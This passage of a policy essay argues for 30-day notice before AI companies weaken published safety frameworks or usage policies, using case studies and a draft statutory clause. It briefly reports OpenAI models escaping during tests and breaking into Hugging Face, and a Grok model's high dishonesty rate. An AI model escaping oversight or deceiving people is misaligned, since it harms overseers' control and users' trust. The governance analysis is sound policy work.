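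The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have kept a few articles until the end of 2032, but not Article 3, according to an April note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed keeping Article 3 indefinitely. In June, it maintained this position and also proposed reviewing the remaining rules every three years, according to Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

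On October 21, the member states agreed on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would repeal only parts of the regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only after its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The 15-day rule therefore remains in force for now, although the Commission would still prefer to end it.

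### When did notice change the outcome?

Facebook owned both of the services whose users revolted, but it responded very differently. In December 2012, 589,141 people voted against its new documents, and it adopted them anyway. In January 2021, people began installing rival apps, and it postponed WhatsApp's new policy within two weeks. The most likely explanation is that losing users threatened Facebook's business, while ignoring a non-binding vote did it almost no harm. The comparison is imperfect because WhatsApp had also threatened to delete accounts and was receiving much more bad press. But it suggests that a notice period is more useful to people who can easily leave than to people who can only object.

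Even then, WhatsApp users who left mostly just delayed the change. A company that thinks its customers have misunderstood a change can explain it better and wait for the anger to fade. Customers may also protest too late, or not at all, if nothing forces them to look at the new rules. WhatsApp's 2016 change met little opposition, even though rival apps already existed. People who aren't customers can't put pressure on a company by leaving, however much a change affects them.

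Because the SEC has a veto, it can stop a rule change that no broker has noticed, as long as its staff read the filing and see the problem. It can also protect investors who have no direct contract with the exchange. Among these cases, this is the only arrangement that lets an outside body stop a properly announced change for everyone. This safeguard is much weaker for changes that take effect at once, because the SEC has to intervene before the rule does harm that the SEC can't undo.

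Making an unannounced change void gives a marketplace a strong reason to send the notice, since otherwise sellers can insist on the old terms. But once the marketplace has waited 15 days, it can usually impose the change it wanted. The penalty therefore protects only the 15-day wait, and sellers still need somewhere else to sell if they want to use that time to bargain.

The right to reject a credit card fee is stronger for the individual customer, who can keep the change from applying to her. It works because a bank can charge one person a fee and not another. An AI company could perhaps do the same with some terms, for instance by letting existing customers refuse a new use of their data. It couldn't do so with a promise to test a model before release, because releasing an untested model only to customers who accept the change would still expose everyone else to the risk.

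## Would a waiting period have stopped the AI companies' edits?

WhatsApp gave its users a month's notice of its 2021 privacy policy, and their protests delayed the policy without changing it. If AI companies had been required to announce each policy change 30 days before it took effect, critics would have seen the change in time to object. Whether the notice would have led to a different policy depends on how much the company stood to gain from the edit and how likely critics were to find it anyway.

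### A simple model of deterrence

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate or a result from a published study.

Suppose a company gains B from loosening a rule in its policy but loses L if critics spot the edit, because some customers leave, staff resign or officials start asking questions. Without a notice rule, critics spot the edit with probability q, so the company expects to lose qL and makes the edit if B is greater than qL. With a notice rule, critics are certain to spot the edit, and the company loses another c for each of the D days it has to wait, so it makes the edit only if B is greater than L + cD.

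Notice therefore deters only edits with a benefit between qL and L + cD. The company wouldn't make less valuable edits even without notice, and would make more valuable ones despite it. If L is 10, c is 0.1 and D is 30, the company loses 3 by waiting.

| Chance of detection (q) | Edits without notice if B exceeds | Edits with notice if B exceeds | Edits that notice deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 13 | B between 6 and 13 |
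| 1 | 10 | 13 | B between 10 and 13 |

In the second row, critics always find the edit promptly, so the company gains nothing by keeping quiet and notice adds only the burden of waiting. In the first row, the band is 7 units wide, with 4 units due to certain detection and 3 to the wait. Requiring companies to publish a redline on the day of the change could achieve the 4 units without a waiting period.

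*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives some idea of q. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified every material change. Where companies gave an account, they clearly identified 36% of the 392 changes, pointed vaguely to another 34%, and gave no hint of the remaining 30%. Someone who relied on these accounts would therefore have learned of 36% to 70% of the changes, depending on how much a vague hint helps. The true q could be higher, because outsiders also compare the texts, or lower, because few people read the announcements. Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand.

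L may be larger before a company signs contracts that depend on the edit. Suppose it wants to let armies use its model. Before it signs with a defence ministry, its engineers can ask it not to bid, and a hospital group can threaten not to renew its own contract if the company does. After it signs, giving in would mean breaking a contract, so protest is less likely to succeed and fewer people will try it. If L were 15 before signing, notice would deter edits worth up to 18.

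But notice could also make L smaller. Headlines about edits by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used the word "quietly", which wouldn't describe a change announced a month ahead.

The model also treats an edit as all or nothing, when a company could choose a smaller one. Suppose a company would gain 12 from deleting a ban and lose 10 to criticism, or gain 6 from adding a narrow exception and lose 2. If q is 0.6 and there is no notice rule, deletion leaves the company 6 ahead and the exception leaves it 4.8 ahead, so it deletes the ban. If notice is required and the company loses 3 by waiting, deletion leaves it 1 behind and the exception leaves it 1 ahead, so the notice rule would soften the edit but not prevent it.

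### What 30 days would have changed

The table assumes that each company announced its edit on the day it actually made it and then waited 30 days.

| Edit | End of the wait | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban | February 9, 2024 | Ban still removed, perhaps with a clearer limit |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | March 6, 2025 | Pledge still removed |
| White House commitments on Anthropic's website | Around the end of March 2025 | Probably no deletion |
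| Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | May 15, 2025 | Persuasion still removed; some testing promises might have survived |
| Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders | June 13, 2025 | An earlier announcement, or a problem for the release of Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | March 26, 2026 | Commitment still removed, with clearer wording |

The Intercept reported within two days that OpenAI had removed its military ban, so detection was close to certain and a notice period would mainly have delayed the edit. OpenAI didn't restore the ban, but this doesn't quite prove that B was greater than L, because OpenAI had already been criticized and couldn't undo that by restoring the ban. Still, its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon suggests that it valued military customers highly.

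The critics The Intercept found were mostly academics and security specialists, who had little leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI's staff might have had more, but there is no public evidence that they tried to use it at the time. If OpenAI had given a month's notice and a reason for the change, critics could have proposed an exception for defensive cybersecurity, which would have covered the work with DARPA. OpenAI would have lost little by accepting this if DARPA was its only concern, but its later conduct suggests that it had others.

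Google's staff had more leverage than outside critics. A month's notice in 2025 would have given employees time to protest, as they did over Project Maven in 2018, before Google started any work under the new principles. But Google had presented military work as part of a contest between democracies and their rivals, and it doesn't appear to have restored the pledge in response to criticism. To reverse the change, employees would probably have needed to threaten Google with as much harm as they did in 2018.

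The deletion on Anthropic's website is different. If the company still followed the commitments, as it claimed, it seems to have had nothing to gain from deleting them. A company that weighed B against L wouldn't have made this edit. A notice rule might have prevented it by forcing someone to list the deleted pledges and ask whether Anthropic still meant to keep them, but the web editor would first have had to recognise that the rule applied to the page.

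OpenAI would probably have removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework even with a waiting period. Its critics included academics and a former employee, none of whom had much power to penalize it, and OpenAI still declined to set thresholds for manipulation when it wrote its legal compliance document a year later. Notice might have helped more with the changes that OpenAI left out of its announcement. Besides the promises on fine-tuned models and audits, Zhu found that OpenAI had dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. Zhu counted 42 material changes in that revision, of which OpenAI's account clearly identified 18. If OpenAI had published a redline a month ahead, outside testers could have asked it to keep the commitment when it could still do so without admitting a mistake.

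Of these edits, the insider exclusion would have been the most immediately difficult to delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after changing its security standard, so under a 30-day rule the old standard would have applied for the first 22 days after the release. Anthropic would have had to announce the change by April 22, delay the model or meet the old standard. It's unclear whether it could have met that standard in May.

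Announcing the change earlier would have been little trouble for Anthropic, since it could have planned for the waiting period. Anthropic's changelog didn't explain why the new standard no longer required the company to stop one skilled employee from publishing the weights, and with earlier notice, security specialists could have asked. The specialists had little leverage, but business customers who cared about the answer could have asked the same question before agreeing to use the model.

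Anthropic would almost certainly still have dropped its commitment to pause. It acted because rivals hadn't made similar promises, and they wouldn't have made them during a 30-day waiting period. Its critics did have some leverage that month, because Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms two days after announcing the new policy, and new customers rewarded it by sending Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. If the change had still been pending, critics could have asked these customers to object, most of whom had probably never heard of the commitment.

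On April 2, 37 days after releasing version 3.0, Anthropic issued version 3.1 because readers had found two passages that could be clearer. A comment period would probably have produced the same clarifications before the policy took effect. In Zhu's comparison of the two versions, four commitments became weaker and one was new, so the changes didn't make the policy stricter overall.

Notice with a redline might have made more difference to an earlier edit. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't meet the required safety procedures. Version 2.0, issued in October 2024, instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" and let the chief executive approve interim measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise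 to pause training if a model's security was inadequate, so Anthropic removed the commitment in stages rather than all at once in 2026. Critics might have defended the original commitment more effectively in 2024, when Anthropic was not yet arguing that competition made it unworkable.

xAI is a harder case for a notice rule. It published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. In the fourth, dated June 30, 2026, it replaced its limit on lying in the MASK test with general criteria for acceptable risk. It had already released a model that exceeded the limit without suffering any obvious loss. If L is close to zero, only the cost of waiting deters the company, and waiting costs little if it never intended to let the limit hold up a release.

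Anthropic gave 35 days' notice before dropping its usage policy's general ban on voter targeting, and it doesn't appear to have changed the text during that time. Any objectors would have been voters and campaign watchdogs, not paying customers. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the others. A waiting period helps most when the company cares little about the wording or is about to rely on the change.

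### Edits that companies changed after criticism

The critics' clearest success came without a notice period. OpenAI agreed to its Pentagon contract on a Friday and announced stronger limits on surveillance the following Monday. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and that one researcher had publicly said the deal wasn't "worth it". Scripps News reported that OpenAI's App Store rating fell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

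This supports the idea that pressure works best before a contract is final. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it, and that the deal had seemed at risk unless they addressed surveillance. The Pentagon had just lost Anthropic as a supplier, so it too had a reason to compromise. Critics still got only part of what they wanted. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on X that the amendment was a significant improvement on surveillance but didn't address autonomous weapons.

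A 30-day wait might have led to more concessions, since OpenAI would have had to defend the full terms before agreeing to them. Employees and analysts had asked for independent lawyers to review the contract and explain it to staff, which is hard to arrange over a weekend. But the speed of the deal added to the anger, as Altman agreed to it hours after the government turned on Anthropic. A month later, fewer people might have been paying attention.

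OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations on ChatGPT is the best example of a looser policy that a company announced in advance and then abandoned. Sam Altman announced the plan in October 2025. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covers his defiant response to objections. OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

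Several things went wrong in those five months:

- OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.
- Some investors thought the feature risked OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).
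- Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages classed roughly 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder put the number of underage users at 100 million a week, so about 12 million of them could have got through.

The technical failures alone might have stopped the launch. The most influential objectors were advisers, staff and investors, who could have learned of the plan without a public announcement. A 30-day wait would have ended in November 2025, when OpenAI still intended to go ahead. The extra months mattered partly because of events at another company. Investors became more nervous after xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Delay can therefore help even when critics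 have no new arguments, but a month may be too short for new evidence to support their case.

These cases can't reliably show how often notice works. Two features of the sample make scrutiny look more effective than it is. News outlets cover the edits that cause the most anger, so L is unusually high here, and critics will probably have less influence over ordinary edits. The changes that companies reversed or amended were also fairly easy to undo: a web page, a few contract clauses and a feature that wasn't ready. But the sample also leaves out any edits that companies never proposed because they expected trouble, which makes scrutiny look less effective than it is.

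### Critics, rivals and governments

Supporters of notice can make a good case without claiming that it would have stopped many edits. A month gives employees time to find out what their company is doing and object together. Customers can ask about a change before renewing a contract. Legislators can ask questions, hold a hearing or threaten to make the old promise compulsory, though they usually can't pass a law in 30 days. The company also has to give its reasons before it knows whether critics will find them convincing. OpenAI gave its reason for the military edit only after The Intercept asked about it.

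A compulsory wait could help a company resist pressure. If the law had required 30 days' notice of any change to Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon, the company could have told Pete Hegseth that it wasn't allowed to agree within the three days his ultimatum gave it. But this would work only if the law covered individual contracts, and even then the Pentagon could have told Anthropic to announce the change that day.

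The case against notice is that leaders who have already decided can wait. They know when the period ends, and critics have to keep people interested until then. Altman first responded to criticism of the erotica plan by defending it, and Facebook adopted its documents after holding votes on them. A company that expects years of revenue from a change loses little by waiting 30 days.

Rivals and governments also exert pressure for much longer than critics do, and can often threaten more. A critic can write an article, but Hegseth could threaten to blacklist Anthropic. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, but in the same month competition led it to give up its commitment to pause. The Center for AI Safety described this as part of a trend of AI companies weakening their commitments as the profits at stake grow. It judged that none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a robust commitment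 against releasing AI systems that it considered highly dangerous.

If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's new policy contains only statements of intent, a month's warning of a change would give critics less to defend than if the company were breaking a promise. The warning would still be useful, for example to a government deciding whether to regulate.

The objection is convincing for the largest edits, such as Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. It is weaker for the many smaller changes in a revision, because rivals and military officials rarely care whether OpenAI promises to test fine-tuned models. A critic who points out such a change early might be the only person pressing the company about it.

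### The restrictions of summer 2026

A rule that delayed every policy change would also delay stricter ones. Such a delay could have been dangerous in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI found that its models had broken into Hugging Face during tests. The Next Web reported that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so wasn't monitoring it.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused runs of its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. In a separate post in early August, it said it had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On August 7, it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. A 30-day wait would have delayed that change until September 6, three days after OpenAI released the model.

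A waiting period for published policies needn't have stopped OpenAI from acting, because a company can pause training or monitor its models without a written rule requiring it. OpenAI did much of this before rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Notice would have delayed only the date from which outsiders could hold OpenAI to its new rules. A waiting period could keep a company from acting if a change in practice legally counts as a policy change, or if staff think they have to follow the old text until the new one takes effect.

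A delay is more harmful when the new rule binds customers. If a company discovers people using its model to attack hospitals in a way its usage policy doesn't clearly prohibit, it needs to be able to cut them off that day. A month's public notice would also reveal the gap to other attackers.

Companies sometimes have no choice about when to make a change. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A uniform waiting period would need exceptions for government orders and emergencies, similar to those in the EU's rules for online marketplaces. It would be simpler to let companies tighten their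 rules at any time.

### A wait for loosening edits only

If the waiting period applied only to edits that loosened a policy, OpenAI could have added every safety measure of that summer to its framework immediately. The wait would still have covered every edit in the earlier table, except the deletion on Anthropic's website if the company could show that it changed nothing. It would also have applied to most revisions of safety frameworks. Zhu found that companies weakened, removed or relocated 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. They strengthened the rest and added 173 new ones, and all of these changes could have taken effect immediately.

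A waiting period would be difficult to apply because companies loosen and tighten rules in the same document. Eleven of the twelve revisions Zhu traced did both. In its April 2026 framework, Meta added 57 commitments and strengthened 13, but weakened 11. One of the 11 was its response to high-risk models, which it changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A company in Meta's position would naturally describe the whole revision as stricter, so the rule would have to apply to each commitment separately. Until the wait ended, the company could follow the new document but keep any old promise that was more demanding.

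A single edit can weaken one part of a commitment and strengthen another. Meta's new rule allowed the release of high-risk models but called for strong evidence that the safeguards would withstand attacks. Zhu marked 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments as mixed and counted them as weakened. A notice rule could likewise apply the waiting period to any edit that loosens part of a commitment.

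People will still disagree about some edits, such as OpenAI's decision to let users override its principle on side effects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) warns that when companies give no reasons, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is weakening a commitment or adapting it to what it has learned. It adds that a company can simplify its public document while making its internal process stricter. Reasons can help outsiders recognize such cases, but they shouldn't decide whether an edit has to wait, because a company can nearly always justify a weaker promise as a response to something it has learned.

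Zhu's results suggest that classifying edits is workable. Two language models that had not done the original coding agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had weakened, strengthened or stayed the same, but much less on how clearly the companies had disclosed the changes. However, Zhu and the models all used the same written rules, and none had a financial interest in the answer, as a company's lawyers would.

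A waiting period for edits that loosen a policy could also make companies reluctant to tighten their rules in an emergency. OpenAI paused a wide range of work after the Hugging Face incident and resumed some of it fairly quickly. If each resumption had required 30 days' notice, OpenAI might have paused less work. The law could avoid this by letting a company announce a temporary restriction with an end date or a condition for lifting it. Ending the restriction as announced would then not count as loosening the policy.

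Many loosening edits are harmless or welcome, such as letting charities produce voter information in more languages. Delaying them for a month does users some harm, but usually less than delaying a restriction that protects people from an attack. The delay also gives time to employees, officials and members of the public who relied on a company's promises about its own conduct, and who currently get none.

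## How could executives get around a notice rule, and how could one be written to hold?

A waiting period for edits that loosen a policy works only if a company has to edit the policy to loosen it. Critics accused xAI in August 2025, and OpenAI and Google in February 2026, of releasing or using models in ways their own frameworks didn't allow. All three disputes were about what the existing text required, so a rule that covered only edits would not have applied to any of them.

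### Reinterpreting a rule

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the row for models rated High in cybersecurity. One column lists the safeguards such a model needs, including safeguards "against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI attached no condition to that entry. A neighbouring column describes the risks. One is that a model could get round OpenAI's own controls, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

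OpenAI argued that the condition applied to the safeguards too. In the safety report that came with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had no evidence that this model had long-range autonomy.

This reading has some basis, since the condition appears in the same row and there is little point in guarding against something a model can't do. But the framework already had a place for that argument. OpenAI's staff are supposed to describe a model's protections in a Safeguards Report, and the framework suggests "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one claim they could make there. OpenAI could have made that claim in a report, along with the evidence and its limitations. Instead, it treated the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason the safeguards weren't needed.

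The evidence would have been thin. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, a US government testing centre, had also seen the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. These findings made it hard to rule out that the model had the kind of autonomy the framework describes, though they didn't prove it.

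Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed with its judgement about autonomy. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

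By July, the same defence was harder to use. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models that broke into Hugging Face had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

xAI didn't claim that its rule was ambiguous. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 26, six days after xAI (2025) last updated its framework. In the card, the company reported the model's 71.9% dishonesty rate without mentioning the 50% limit. It wrote that the score raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet in the same card, it gave the possibility of general chat as its reason for running the tests.

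A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged the breach. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding agent than in a chatbot. An agent can run the code it writes, so a false report about what it has done could hide damage. If xAI thought coding models deserved an exemption, it could have written one into the framework. When xAI (2025) revised the framework in December, it kept the limit and added no exemption.

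A company can also change the test. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that xAI measured honesty with "a modified version" of the MASK questions. The modification may have improved the test, but an easier version would have loosened the limit without changing the number in the framework.

Google's dispute was about which model it had released. On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done further evaluations, and that these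 confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model from the start.

Even if Google was right about the underlying model, a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance. Google may have kept its promise through the further evaluations, but the only evidence outsiders had was Google's own statement.

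A notice rule could counter OpenAI's defence by treating a new interpretation as a change, much as the SEC does with stock exchanges. But OpenAI would reply that it had always meant the rule that way, so nothing had changed. To avoid that argument, a legislature could require the stricter reasonable reading of an unclear rule to apply until 30 days after the company clarifies it. Courts often do something similar with contracts, reading an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. OpenAI published its clarification on February 5, so under this rule the stricter reading would have applied until March 7.

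That wouldn't help with the other two disputes. xAI appears simply to have broken its rule, so someone would need the power to enforce it. In Google's case, someone would have to find out which model was running.

Notice could even make reinterpretation more common, because it would slow down edits but not interpretation. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But executives who had to wait 30 days to change a threshold would have one more reason to decide that a model hadn't reached it.

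### Vague promises and complete rewrites

Executives can avoid future notices by publishing a rule so vague that they never need to change it. In December 2025, xAI had two numerical conditions for releasing a model. One was the limit on lying. The other was that the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a biology and chemistry set that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The version that took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026) contains neither number. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", based on an overall judgement of the evidence. It could therefore accept more risk next year without editing the policy.

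The June version is stricter in some ways. It commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year and adds harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. But the two documents are organised so differently that a reader would have to search both to discover that the limits were gone. The June version has no changelog and no explanation for dropping the limits. xAI had said the December version complied with SB 53, which requires a company to justify a material change.

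A redline isn't much help with a complete rewrite, because it marks nearly all the old text as deleted and nearly all the new text as added. A company should also have to list every commitment in the old version and mark each as kept, strengthened, weakened or removed. That would take its staff some work, but they know the old document better than anyone.

Vague wording can also leave people arguing about whether a model has crossed a threshold. After the Hugging Face break-in, several safety experts told Nolan that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which requires a halt to development. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the models had reached it, but acknowledged that the phrase might require more serious flaws than the ones the models had used. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's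 questions about this and promised a technical report. Under the framework, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it's unclear whether a model is covered.

Companies can put new rules in documents that a notice law doesn't mention. OpenAI published its summer 2026 monitoring requirements in a blog post. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that by August 19, OpenAI's safety page had stopped featuring the April 2025 Preparedness Framework in favor of newer material, including that post. The framework still applied, but a notice law limited to documents called frameworks would not have covered the newer rules.

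### Private exceptions, emergencies and repeal

A company can leave a public rule in place and exempt particular customers from it. Under its December framework, xAI could give "large enterprise customers under contract" answers about weapons and cyberattacks that its models would otherwise refuse to provide, if it knew the customers' purpose was harmless. Anthropic's usage policy also allows different terms for some government customers. Such exceptions can be useful, since a vaccine laboratory may need information about pathogens that a company shouldn't give to everyone. But a company could exempt so many customers that the public rule protects very little.

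A notice rule could require the company to announce each new kind of exception, including which rule it lifts and for what sort of customer, without naming anyone. This is harder for classified contracts, so the company might have to give the details to a security-cleared auditor instead.

Emergencies rarely justify skipping notice for an edit that loosens a policy. The restrictions OpenAI imposed after the Hugging Face break-in tightened its rules, so they wouldn't have needed an exception. An exception would be more justified if a hospital were under cyberattack and its security staff wanted a model to analyse the malware, but the usage policy forbade such analysis. The AI company should be able to lift that ban the same afternoon.

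Executives would be tempted to claim an emergency when a rival released a model or a large customer set a deadline. Federal agencies make similar arguments when they invoke good cause, and courts have refused to count compliance costs as an emergency. A rule for AI companies should explicitly exclude commercial reasons and make any emergency change expire.

Finally, a company could repeal the notice rule. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document". If a promise of notice were just another paragraph in such a document, the board could delete it and weaken everything else the same day. Treating the deletion as a loosening edit would add 30 days, but the board could still repeal the rule after that, much as Facebook followed its own procedure to abolish user votes. Gallagher quotes a 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that voluntary safety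 policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". To prevent that, the duty to give notice has to come from a statute or a contract that the company can't change alone.

### Changing the model instead of the text

A company can also train a model to behave differently from its published behaviour document. The difference may be innocent, because training is imprecise and always leaves some gap between the document and the model. OpenAI was still exploring new ways to train its models on the Model Spec when it published the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

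That gap would also make a deliberate change hard to recognise. Suppose a company's leaders wanted its model to go easier on a politician they needed as an ally. Editing the behaviour document would reveal what they were doing, and the edit wouldn't change the model anyway. They would do better to leave the promise of fairness in place and change the training.

According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card*, xAI uses another language model during training to rate how serious any undesirable behaviour is, and lowers the reward accordingly. An engineer could weaken a rule with a small change, such as instructing that model to treat certain answers as harmless or reducing the penalty.

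A system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation, is even easier to change. xAI put a fixed reminder of its safety policy in the system prompt of Grok Code Fast 1 and reported in the model card that including the policy let the model refuse "far more harmful requests". Someone with access could remove the reminder in minutes, without retraining the model.

If companies published their system prompts, trackers could compare versions as they do with policies. Outsiders would still have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use, and they would learn nothing about training. Repeated tests of what a model refuses can reveal some changes, but not who made them or why.

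A notice rule should therefore require an internal change log that an outside auditor can inspect. The log should record every change to system prompts, filters, safety tests and the instructions used to reward a model, with the date, the purpose and the person who approved it. It should also record which model runs behind each product name, which would have settled most of the Deep Think dispute. Software should create the entries, since someone hiding a change from the public would probably leave it out of a log kept by hand.

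The auditor would compare the log with the published documents and report any change the company should have announced. This wouldn't catch everything, because a training run can involve millions of examples and a model may pick up a bias that nobody intended. But an order to favour a politician usually has to pass through several people and systems, and each one makes the order harder to keep out of the log.

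OpenAI already produces some of the records an auditor would need, including its safety reviews at each stage of development. It says its own advisory group may examine the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outside auditor could read the same records without OpenAI having to create a second set.

### A model clause

A legislature could put most of these protections into a short clause:

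1. This clause covers every rule that a company publishes about the use, behaviour or dangerous capabilities of its models, wherever it publishes the rule.
2. A change is material if it alters what the company or its users are bound to do. A new interpretation, a new test for an existing limit and an exception for a customer all count as changes. If a rule is unclear, the stricter reasonable reading applies until the company changes the rule under this clause.
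3. For each material change, the company must publish a full redline and its reasons. It must also list every commitment in the old version as kept, strengthened, weakened or removed.
4. A change that weakens any part of a commitment takes effect 30 days after this notice. Other changes may take effect at once. Ending a temporary restriction as announced is not a change.
5. A company may weaken a commitment at once if waiting would probably cause death, serious injury or major damage. Competition, lost revenue and a customer's deadline do not qualify. The company must give notice the same day. The change expires after 30 days, and the company may not repeat it for the same reason.
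6. A change that weakens a commitment has no effect without this notice, and the company must keep following the old commitment.
7. Amending or repealing this clause counts as weakening a commitment.

A company could adopt the same words voluntarily, but then item 6 would depend on the company being willing to keep a promise it had just tried to drop. In a statute, item 6 would let a regulator treat the old commitment as still in force, provided the statute also required companies to follow their published commitments, as California and New York do for safety frameworks. Item 7 would add little to a statute, because only the legislature could repeal the clause.

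### The January 2024 edit under the clause

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on military use. This was a material change under item 2 because it lifted a restriction on customers. The changelog entry about "clearer" policies wouldn't have satisfied the rule. OpenAI would have had to publish a redline with the words "military and warfare" struck out and mark the ban as removed.

OpenAI would also have had to give a reason. It might have mentioned its work with DARPA, or just repeated that it wanted the policy to be clearer. The clause doesn't require a good reason, but the one about clarity would have looked odd next to an entry reading "military ban: removed".

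The rewrite also extended the weapons rule from developing weapons to using them. That change could have applied immediately, but the military ban would have stayed in force until February 9. OpenAI couldn't have claimed an emergency, since nothing suggests that delaying the DARPA work by a month would have caused serious harm.

If OpenAI had made the edit silently, the ban would have remained in force. An army that signed up on January 11 would have been breaking the policy, regardless of the wording on the website. OpenAI first gave its full reason for the edit in the statement that The Intercept had added by January 16. If OpenAI had published a proper notice that day, the ban would have ended on February 15.

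The clause could also have affected OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, but only if the contract allowed something that the public policy prohibited, such as using the model to develop weapons. That permission would then have counted as an exception for a customer. OpenAI announced the agreement on February 28, so the exception couldn't have begun before March 30.

### Would companies promise less?

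The most serious objection is that companies would respond by publishing vaguer promises, or none. The clause would bind a company to each specific promise for at least 30 days after the company wanted to drop it, so a cautious lawyer might advise moving the details into an internal document. OpenAI, for example, might move the practices in its Preparedness Framework that it describes as going beyond the law.

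The clause covers existing promises, because moving a detailed commitment out of the public document or replacing it with a vague one would weaken the commitment and so require 30 days' notice. Critics could then see exactly what the company was withdrawing. xAI also dropped its numerical limits with no such rule in place, so companies have other reasons to be vague.

This answer doesn't work for promises that a company hasn't made yet. A new company could publish a short, vague framework and never have to give notice of anything. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring, for instance, that a framework name each test, the result that triggers action and the action that follows, while letting the company choose the numbers. Some promises would probably still never be made, though nobody can say how many.

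### Security and free speech

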